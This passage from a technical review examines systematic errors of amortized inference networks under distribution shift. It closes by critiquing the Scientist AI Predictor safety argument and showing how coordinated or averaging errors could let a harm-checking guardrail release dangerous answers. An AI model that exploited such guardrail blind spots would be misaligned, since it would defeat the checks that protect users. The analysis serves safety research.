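where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The hidden vector w, called the task, stays the same within a sequence, and the network predicts each y from the pairs before it. Like a PFN, it learns from simulated datasets and answers in one pass. It trains on squared error, so its best possible output is the posterior mean of y.

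Before training, they drew M tasks from a standard Gaussian, and they then used only those M tasks, with fresh x values and noise each time. The training prior is therefore a list of M equally likely vectors. They compared the network with two exact Bayesian answers:

- The discrete estimator is the answer for the M training tasks. It averages the M vectors and weights each by exp(−Σ(yⱼ − w · xⱼ)² / 2σ²), so the tasks that fit the examples best count most.
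- Ridge regression is the answer if w can be any vector from the Gaussian. It estimates w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the x values seen so far and y their targets.

Suppose the true slope in a one-dimensional regression task is 3, but the only training tasks had slopes of −1 and 1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 3, the discrete estimator returns almost exactly 1, and ridge regression returns 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. After ten such examples, ridge regression returns 2.93, while the discrete estimator still returns 1 and would do so however many more examples were added.

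With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the discrete estimator's. The transformer was nearly optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the discrete estimator, although this meant it no longer fully minimized its training loss.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training longer or with larger batches. More training moved the network towards the discrete estimator below the threshold, as one would expect, but towards ridge regression above it. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this, so the effect does not seem to come from stopping too early.

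Another possible explanation is that the network blurs the training vectors together because it cannot store thousands of them exactly. The researchers tested this with an estimator that replaces each training task with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this estimator. When the tasks were drawn from a Laplace distribution instead, the networks above the threshold approached the best estimator for that distribution, so their results were not simply due to a built-in bias toward Gaussians.

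A network that acts like ridge regression makes errors relative to the posterior for its M training tasks, but anyone who knows the formulas for ridge regression and that posterior can calculate the approximate size and direction of the error for any input. On new tasks, the same departure from the training prior improves the network's predictions.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much the training tasks differed from one another. Each task was a unit vector in ten dimensions, and the training tasks came from a cap containing every unit vector within an angle φ of a fixed pole. They trained twelve networks, with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each at all angles from the pole.

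Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including in directions almost opposite the pole, which were not in their training data. When the y values were noisy, the change happened at about 135° instead.

Exact inference under the training prior cannot predict a direction outside the cap, because that prior gives all such directions zero probability. At best, it can choose the nearest direction inside. For a 120° cap and a test direction at 175°, the nearest direction is 55° away, giving a squared error of 2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85. This is only slightly better than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. The network's error was far lower than either.

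The threshold was near 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The cap's large coverage in ten dimensions therefore does not seem to explain the result. The threshold was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, and a repeat run with new starting weights and newly drawn tasks gave consistent results. These separately trained networks thus depart from exact inference in the same way.

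The number of tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained a further 480 networks, combining twelve cap sizes with between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalized only within it, and generalizing everywhere required a wide cap.

This success does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the distribution of x changed, when the rule linking x to y was a new kind, or when the test tasks were orthogonal to the training tasks. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-2 model given an unfamiliar type of function acted as if it were fitting a familiar type to the examples, and tended to use one with a low error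 on them. Exact inference with a wrong model does something similar when it settles on the closest available parameter value, a result that Chatha and colleagues call "wrong-yet-interpretable".

### Bias that comes with the training prior

A network can also be wrong in a predictable direction because it has learned its training prior well. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) studied PFNs that estimate the average effect of a treatment from observational data. The difficulty with such data is confounding, where the treated patients already differed from the others before treatment.

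Suppose half of a group of cancer patients have severe tumours and half have mild ones. Doctors give radiotherapy to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and it shrinks every tumour by 2 cm. Severe tumours end at 4 cm with treatment and 6 cm without it, while mild tumours end at 1 cm with treatment and 3 cm without it. Treated tumours therefore average 3.4 cm and untreated ones 3.6 cm. An analyst who ignored severity would conclude that radiotherapy shrinks tumours by 0.2 cm.

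Melnychuk and colleagues show that the synthetic prior of existing PFNs can give most of its probability to processes with almost no confounding. Such a prior pulls the estimated effect from the correct −2 towards the raw difference of −0.2. This bias can remain as the data grow, although a large dataset ordinarily overrides the prior. Their correction compares each patient's real outcome with the predicted one and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their characteristics. In experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, the corrected estimates came to match those of a standard statistical method as the datasets grew.

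The direction of the error can be just as clear when the simulator is wrong. *Reframing Video Inverse Tone Mapping as Blind Posterior Inference* (2026) considers a network that restores the original brightness of video. A camera records everything above some brightness c as pure white, so for a white pixel the network averages over all values above c. If the real camera reaches white at a lower brightness than the cameras in training, the network leaves out the lowest possible values and its estimate is always too bright. For example, with a standard Gaussian prior, a network that assumes c = 1 would estimate 1.53, but if the camera's real threshold is c = 0, the correct estimate is 0.80. The error on unfamiliar video content also had a consistent direction, but the paper derives no such rule for it.

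Exact inference under the same assumptions would produce both errors, so neither is part of the amortization gap. Every network that accurately learns the same prior or simulator will have them too.

### Retreat to an average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs move towards the optimal constant solution, the best answer it could give without seeing the input. This challenges the common view that networks behave erratically on such inputs. For a classifier, the optimal constant solution is how often each label occurs in the training data. For a network that outputs a Gaussian, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels, so the prediction should become less certain as the input becomes less familiar.

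They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several architectures. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish them, and 1 means it always could. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant. This trend was fairly consistent across datasets, with five training runs for each.

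In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer's weights in a trained network respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant. They also proved that signals can fade this way in a simplified type of deep network.

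Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarially altered images of digits produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The second exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This error is also predictable, but it comes from relying too much on one feature.

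The distance to the constant is a fair measure only if the test sets have roughly the same mix of labels. The evidence from Amazon reviews is also limited, because it includes only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. It remains unclear when the tendency is reliable, and the results on faces show that it can depend on the type of corruption even within a single network.

### Neglect and overuse of evidence

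Gershman, who had earlier proposed amortized inference as an account of human thought, also worked on a theory of the mistakes it tends to produce. Psychologists had found that people sometimes give too little weight to prior probabilities and sometimes too little to new evidence. *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains both errors with one mechanism. A network of limited capacity learns to be accurate on average over the queries it receives, so it handles common queries better than rare ones. Whether it under-reacts or over-reacts to evidence depends on which queries were common in training. In an experiment with people, changing the mix of queries could make participants give too little weight to either the prior probabilities or the evidence.

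For example, let θ have the prior N(0, 1), and suppose some instruments measure it with noise variance 1/4 and others with noise variance 4. The correct posterior mean is 0.8 times the reading for a precise instrument and 0.2 times the reading for a noisy one. A network too limited to take account of the instrument has to use a single weight for all readings. Minimizing the average squared error gives a weight of 1 / (1 + v), where v is the average noise variance in training.

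| Share of precise instruments in training | Weight the network learns | With a precise instrument (correct weight 0.8) | With a noisy instrument (correct weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.62 | Mild under-reaction | Strong over-reaction |
| 10% | 0.22 | Strong under-reaction | Almost correct |

Any two networks with this limitation and the same training mix would make the same errors.

A network can also neglect evidence temporarily. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on tasks from a narrow cap began by using only the part of each x that points along the pole. Early in training, a network with a 45° cap had about the same loss as one whose data contained only that part. It learned to use the other directions later. This order makes sense because all tasks in a narrow cap point roughly the same way, so most of the variation in y comes from that direction. But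 a network that stopped at this stage would miss most of the evidence for a task far from the pole.

PFNs can make the opposite mistake. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that in common PFN priors, the distribution of the features and the labelling rule are not independent. TabICL's prior, for example, mixes datasets built from neural networks with datasets built from decision trees. If the two types differ in their features as well as their labelling rules, the features alone are evidence about the rule. This evidence is legitimate when the prior is right, and Kobialka and colleagues built a PFN that uses it to learn from additional unlabelled rows.

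When no task in the prior matches the real data, the clue can mislead. As the context grows, the posterior typically concentrates on the task that minimizes

KL(real features ‖ task's features) + KL(real labels ‖ task's labels)

where the second term compares labels for the same features, averaged over the real data. Suppose task A has a feature term of 0.1 nats and a label term of 0.3, while task B has 0.6 and 0.05. Task B predicts labels much better, but its total is 0.65 against 0.4 for task A. After 100 rows, the evidence favors task A by a factor of about e²⁵, or 70 billion. The PFN's predictions would then follow the worse labelling rule, and a larger context would only make it more certain.

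Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large. This trade-off does not arise if features and labelling rules are independent under the prior. The proof concerns exact inference and does not show how often the problem occurs with real datasets. But trained networks do learn the dependence. On a small prior where the exact answers could be computed, a version of TabICL closely followed the answer that uses the features of the row to be labelled as evidence about the labelling rule.

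### Which patterns appear in NPE

Most of this evidence comes from networks that predict labels or single numbers, so it may not apply to NPE. The table sorts the patterns and adds what the earlier experiments found in NPE networks.

| Pattern | Related networks | NPE networks |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat to an average | Image and text networks on many kinds of unfamiliar input | Parameters the network has not learned; networks with a sensitivity penalty; domain adaptation under a prior shift |
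| A changed prior | Transformers that act on a broader prior than the training tasks; PFNs that assume too little confounding | The posterior for whatever prior supplied the training parameters; no sign of a broader one |
| Neglect of evidence | Limited networks with an uneven mix of queries; VAEs denied part of the data | Parameters the network has not learned |
| Overuse of evidence | PFNs that trade label fit for feature fit; the age network's response to noise | Irrelevant summaries, with no direction common to all networks |

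For NPE, the optimal constant solution is the prior, so if Kang and colleagues' pattern held, posteriors for data unlike the training data would widen toward the prior.

NPE networks return the prior for parameters they have failed to learn, but they do this on ordinary data. On unfamiliar data, the controlled tests mostly found the opposite. In Mishra and colleagues' Gaussian problem, for example, the posterior shrank to almost zero width. These results probably differ from Kang and colleagues' claim because that claim covers only inputs with many dimensions, such as images, whereas the tests used short lists of numbers. A summary 17 standard deviations from its usual value enters the network as a very large number, so its signal may grow instead of fading. NPE networks that take images or long recordings as input could behave more as Kang and colleagues describe.

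When Elsemüller and colleagues gave Gaussian data the wrong amount of scatter, NPE networks were less sensitive to the change than the exact posterior was. A network might widen its posterior when the points spread out, which exact inference with a fixed scatter cannot do. Such widening would be useful, but the result is hard to interpret because the comparison does not show whether it happened.

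Papamakarios and Murray's theorem implies that, when the prior changes, an ideal network inherits a bias in the same direction as that of exact inference. There is no comparable evidence that NPE networks act on a broader prior, as the regression transformers did. A network that acted on a broader prior should have done at least as well as the exact posterior in Elsemüller and colleagues' tests with a wrong prior, but none did. In *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, a version of NPE built on a pretrained PFN held up better than ordinary NPE over a wider range of wrong priors and likelihoods, but its results also got worse under them.

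Overuse of evidence has the strongest support in controlled tests of NPE itself. In both Cannon and colleagues' experiments and Schmitt and colleagues' network with four summaries, the exact posterior did not depend on a feature of the data that changed the network's output. An analyst can predict which datasets will cause trouble and that the error will tend to grow as the irrelevant feature becomes more unusual. The direction of the error is harder to predict, because it may differ from one network to the next. A single network could still err consistently. For example, if it has learned to raise its estimate when the scatter is too large, it may do so for every dataset with too much scatter, and an analyst who had caught the error once could then predict it. Neither study tested whether individual networks are consistent in this way.

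## Whether patterned errors would show a drifting internal criterion

Suppose two networks both overestimate θ whenever a reading is unusually high, but for different reasons. Distinguishing them requires testing them on low readings as well. One network extends a slightly wrong straight line, so it will underestimate θ when a reading is unusually low. The other gives large values of θ wherever training has left the answer open, so it will overestimate θ for low readings too.

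### Four explanations and their predictions

Errors on unusual inputs have at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | One network, different inputs | Networks with different random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | An error on one input does not help predict the next | Errors differ in direction, and averaging removes much of them |
| Shared habits of extrapolation | The direction depends on where the input lies relative to the training data | Errors agree within an architecture and may change with it |
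| One changed prior or likelihood | A single altered model accounts for every error | Errors agree if training favors the altered model |
| A criterion that favors certain conclusions | Errors favor the same conclusions wherever training leaves room | Errors agree if training creates the preference; otherwise each network may have its own |

The errors of Cannon and colleagues' networks changed unpredictably with the seed, which would fit accidents. Falling back to an average is a habit of extrapolation. The best example of a changed prior is the regression transformers that used a broader one. There is no comparable evidence yet for a criterion that favors certain conclusions, but hardly anyone has looked for one.

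If networks trained from different seeds make similar errors, that is weak evidence for a drifting internal criterion, because habits and changed priors would also produce similar errors. Such a criterion could still exist if their errors differ, since each network could have picked up its own preference by chance. Comparing one network's errors across different inputs is more informative.

A drifting criterion need not be biased toward one answer. The share rule in the officer puzzle drifts, but its confidence is too low for eight defectors out of ten and too high for one out of one. A criterion biased toward one conclusion, such as "this plan is harmless", across many different inputs would be more worrying for safety.

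### Why coherence proves little

One might look for a criterion by asking whether a network's answers are coherent, meaning that they all follow by Bayes' rule from a single model. But every network passes that test. Take any distribution m(x) over the data and multiply it by the network's output:

joint(θ, x) = m(x) q(θ | x)

The network's output q(θ | x) is the exact posterior of the joint distribution q(θ | x)m(x). The implied prior is the average of q(θ | x) over m(x), and the implied likelihood is the joint distribution divided by that prior. Even a network that assigned posteriors to observations at random would be exactly Bayesian for some very strange simulator.

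Economists face the same problem when they study people. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) shows that any behavior in an experiment, including apparent overconfidence, is consistent with Bayesian updating if there are no limits on how the subjects might understand the experiment. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) reaches a similar result for choices over time. Any beliefs that explain the choices could have come from Bayesian updating, so researchers cannot use the choices to test whether people update that way.

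We can test this once we fix part of the model. If the prior must be p(θ), the network is Bayesian only if its posteriors average to p(θ) under some distribution of readings m(x). The saturating network, whose mean always stays between −2 and 2, fails this test. Its outputs are all Gaussians with variance 1/2, which average to N(0, 1) only if their means follow N(0, 1/2), and that distribution extends beyond ±2. So no likelihood makes this network exact for the prior N(0, 1). The discrepancy is small, however, because its posteriors have a variance of 0.996 instead of 1 when averaged over simulated readings.

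McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, study a related case, in which an analyst replaces the likelihood with a loss function ℓ and uses

q(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η ℓ(θ; x))

Here π is a fixed prior and η sets how strongly the data count. They prove that this is a Bayesian posterior for that prior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. They also propose checking whether the integral of exp(−ηℓ) over all possible data is the same for every θ. As stated, this check is too strict. Adding x² to a valid loss changes the integral but not the posterior, so the check should allow an extra weight that depends only on x.

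### Subtracting the correct answer

When the nominal posterior is available, we can subtract its logarithm from the network's and look at what remains, the residual:

r(θ, x) = log q(θ | x) − log p(θ | x)

If the network applies the correct likelihood with a different prior π′, the likelihood cancels:

r(θ, x) = log π′(θ) − log p(θ) + a term without θ

The part that depends on θ is then the same for every observation. Two observations can be enough to refute this prediction.

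The table applies the test to four networks for the instrument with prior N(0, 1) and noise variance 1. The first network behaves as if the prior were N(0, 4), and the second as if the noise variance were 4. The third is the saturating network. The fourth is exact for readings between −5 and 5, but its mean is too high by 1 outside that range. The table omits terms without θ.

| Network | x = −10 | x = 0 | x = 6 | x = 10 |
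|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior N(0, 4) | 0.375θ² | 0.375θ² | 0.375θ² | 0.375θ² |
| Noise variance 4 | 0.375θ² + 7.5θ | 0.375θ² | 0.375θ² − 4.5θ | 0.375θ² − 7.5θ |
| Saturating | 6θ | 0 | −2θ | −6θ |
| Favors large θ | 2θ | 0 | 2θ | 2θ |

At x = 0, the network with the wrong prior and the network with the wrong noise return the same posterior, N(0, 0.8), so this observation can't distinguish them. At x = 10, their posterior means are 8 and 2, respectively.

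A single changed prior can't explain the saturating network's errors, because the residual is −2θ at one reading and −6θ at another. The network doesn't consistently favor large or small values either, because the residual changes sign between high and low readings. The last network's residual has the same sign at high and low readings and disappears on ordinary data, as we would expect from a criterion that favors large θ wherever possible.

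Training would do little to correct either of these two networks, since each adds only about 0.0004 nats to the loss. The wrong prior and the wrong noise variance each add 0.16 nats, about 400 times as much, because they cause errors on ordinary readings too. A changed prior is therefore more likely to survive training if it differs from the true one only at parameter values the simulator rarely uses.

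Varying the number of independent readings, n, gives a further test. A changed prior leaves the same residual for every n, while a changed likelihood adds a term for each reading. In an example from McAlinn and Takanashi, an analyst estimates the scale σ of Gaussian data y using the loss Σy²/(2σ²), which omits the term n log σ from the negative log-likelihood. That term penalizes large values of σ, and without it the loss favors a larger σ whatever the data are. With η = 1, the residual is n log σ. If all the datasets are the same size, this looks exactly like a changed prior, but the residual grows with n, and a real prior cannot depend on how much data will arrive.

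The share rule's errors cannot be explained by a changed prior, a changed likelihood that still treats the officers as independent, or both together. Its log-odds are 0.85 too high for one defector, 0.85 too low for one loyal officer, and exactly right for any pair. A changed prior would shift the log-odds equally in all these cases, and a changed likelihood of this kind would double the error when a second defector is added.

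The test needs a likelihood but not the normalized posterior. Apart from a constant, the residual is minus the logarithm of the importance weight, and the self-consistency penalty increases with the variation in this same quantity. Gravitational-wave researchers already compute these weights for dozens of real events and could plot them against each parameter, then compare the slopes between events. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an NPE network.

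If the supposed preference can vary freely from one input to the next, it can explain any set of errors after the fact, just as any network can be called coherent if the analyst is free to choose the model. A fairer test is to estimate the preference from half of the unusual inputs and use it to predict the direction of the errors on the other half.

### Published coherence checks

Published tests mostly use a weaker property, the martingale property, which can be checked without a reference posterior. A Bayesian's beliefs are a martingale, meaning that the belief they expect to hold next equals, on average, the one they hold now, so someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

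Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, start from the similar idea that merely thinking about data that might arrive adds no information, so it should leave the prior unchanged. They show that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule that satisfies this principle.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test language models. They gave a model a list of observations whose order did not matter, such as 50 coin flips, and let it continue the list. On average, its predictions should not change as it adds its own flips, because those contain no new information. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations were more common over 100. On data from a Gaussian, all the models except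 GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

These models are several generations old. Their failures also do not have to come from a consistent preference, since Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones.

The direction of the changes is the subject of He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They asked language models to reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of scientific papers. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that it expressed at each stage. They then fitted

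change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be zero on average. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the models' beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. With M = 0.1, roughly the average for contested opinions, a model that starts at 0.9 moves up 0.04 more per step than one that starts at 0.5. Random errors in reading the earlier belief would push M down, so they cannot explain the positive values. All three exceptions came from the paper reviews with a prompt that instructed the model to stick to its first view, although that instruction should have raised M.

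A positive M can also come from perfect updating that starts from a poor prior. Suppose that events to which a model gives 70% happen 90% of the time, and events to which it gives 30% happen 10% of the time. Good evidence will then usually raise the high forecasts and lower the low ones. The positive M would reflect a changed prior rather than biased updating. But such updates should make the forecasts more accurate, and He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in settings with larger M, which makes this explanation less likely.

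A similar test could work for an NPE network that accepts any number of independent readings, and it would need only a simulator. One would draw θ from the network's posterior for an unusual dataset, simulate one more reading from that θ, and run the network on the enlarged dataset. The new posteriors, averaged over many repetitions, should equal the original. A network with a changed prior would pass because it still treats each reading correctly, while a network with a changed likelihood would generally fail. This test can be applied to a single unusual dataset, whereas coverage is averaged over all the simulated datasets.

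### The Scientist AI argument

One proposal for safe AI depends on how a network's errors relate to each other. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend building Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals. Its training objective would have a single optimum, the correct conditional probability, and they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it.

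*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the network at the centre of this design. The Predictor takes a question and some context in ordinary language and returns a probability. Its target is the exact posterior given a fixed dataset, so it is an amortized inference network with an enormous range of possible inputs. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for such a system but do not build one.

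The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, its answers would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. This definition measures the increase under the exact posterior, so the argument does not cover harms that the posterior fails to predict.

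The argument concerns harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause such harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many separate questions, in a way that keeps the harmful plan going. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible Predictors make such coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favors them. They require that training never reward a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

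To make this precise, they sort Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. Their theorem is

P(training gives a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random. Training can multiply a band's initial share by at most C_bad, the enrichment factor. After any number of training steps, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same bound for the overall share.

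If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a billion. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that both are small.

For R_shell, they imagine a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They describe the 1% as illustrative and stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

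### Ten misses with one cause

The result in that example depends heavily on the assumption that the misses are independent. Ten independent misses with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if one Predictor in a thousand has a single fault that produces all ten misses, the joint probability is about 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times larger.

The fault would be hard to detect by testing one question at a time, because it raises the miss rate on each question only from 1% to 1.1%. It would be easier to detect with pairs of questions, because it raises the share of Predictors that miss both from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

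The theorem remains true in this case. R_shell is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, so it already includes any shared fault that exists before training. If the fault appears during training, C_bad has to account for it. For example, if the dangerous share rose from 10⁻²⁰ before training to 10⁻³ afterwards, C_bad would be at least 10¹⁷. The bound would then be at least 10⁻³, which is much less reassuring.

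Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training points towards harm, so any enrichment would be accidental. This is a good reason to doubt that training would create a preference for harmful outcomes, but it is less convincing for habits of extrapolation. The patterns in earlier experiments arose without any reward for consequences, and a habit can coordinate errors even if nothing directs them towards harm.

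Suppose, for instance, that the Predictor's estimates default to an average on unfamiliar questions. When the guardrail queries the Predictor about an unfamiliar plan, the estimates for releasing and withholding the answer could both move to the same average rate of harm. The difference between them would be zero, so the system would release the answer under any positive threshold. This would happen for every sufficiently unfamiliar plan, even though the Predictor has no preference for harm.

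A changed prior can be less of a problem for this guardrail. If the Predictor's prior odds of the harm are ten times too low and everything else is right, both estimates shift by the same amount in log-odds, so the difference between them in log-odds stays correct. The error would matter if the Predictor instead gave too low a prior to the hypothesis that the system's own answers can cause harm.

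The paper's more detailed bound shows where shared causes enter. Within a band, the dangerous share after training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

N is the number of patterns of error that could lead to the harm, and d is roughly the number of questions on which a Predictor can vary. Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. K₀ accounts for random starting weights that favor dangerous Predictors. K accounts for features visible to training, such as gradients, that happen to be associated with danger. If dΨ is much larger than the other terms, the share is tiny.

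The main weakness, which Bengio and colleagues identify, is that Ψ can collapse if the harmful errors lie along flat directions, meaning changes to the Predictor that hardly affect its loss. In NPE, errors on rare inputs also hardly affect the loss, as the saturating network shows. To address this, their design requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about safety, which should make errors on those questions raise the loss more. That would help on average, but a particular kind of harmful plan could still be rare among the safety questions.

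Their treatment of symmetry has a similar limit. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence each step. A Predictor that treats up and down alike cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, but it can steer it towards zero, because that behavior is symmetric. The saturating network's pull towards moderate values has the same symmetry. The formal requirement applies to the training process and not to each Predictor, so it does not prevent a symmetric habit like this.

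The guarantee also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, even if one of them is serious. It covers coordinated errors whatever their cause, because whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on what its answers would do.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler fallback argument that does not need C_bad. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system is then safe if the guardrail would be adequate with exact answers. They accept that a Predictor with finite training may remain overconfident on rare questions. Above a certain number of tasks, more training moved the regression transformers away from the exact posterior for their training prior, which is a further reason for caution.

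Researchers could already look for shared causes of errors in small NPE problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. With a fast simulator, the stand-in for a dangerous Predictor could be a network that badly underestimates the probability of a large θ on ten observations, each unusual in a different way. If one network in a thousand had a single fault that caused all ten errors, training 3,000 networks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That network's residuals on other observations would help show whether it extrapolates in a consistent way or favors small θ everywhere. Finding many such networks would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.
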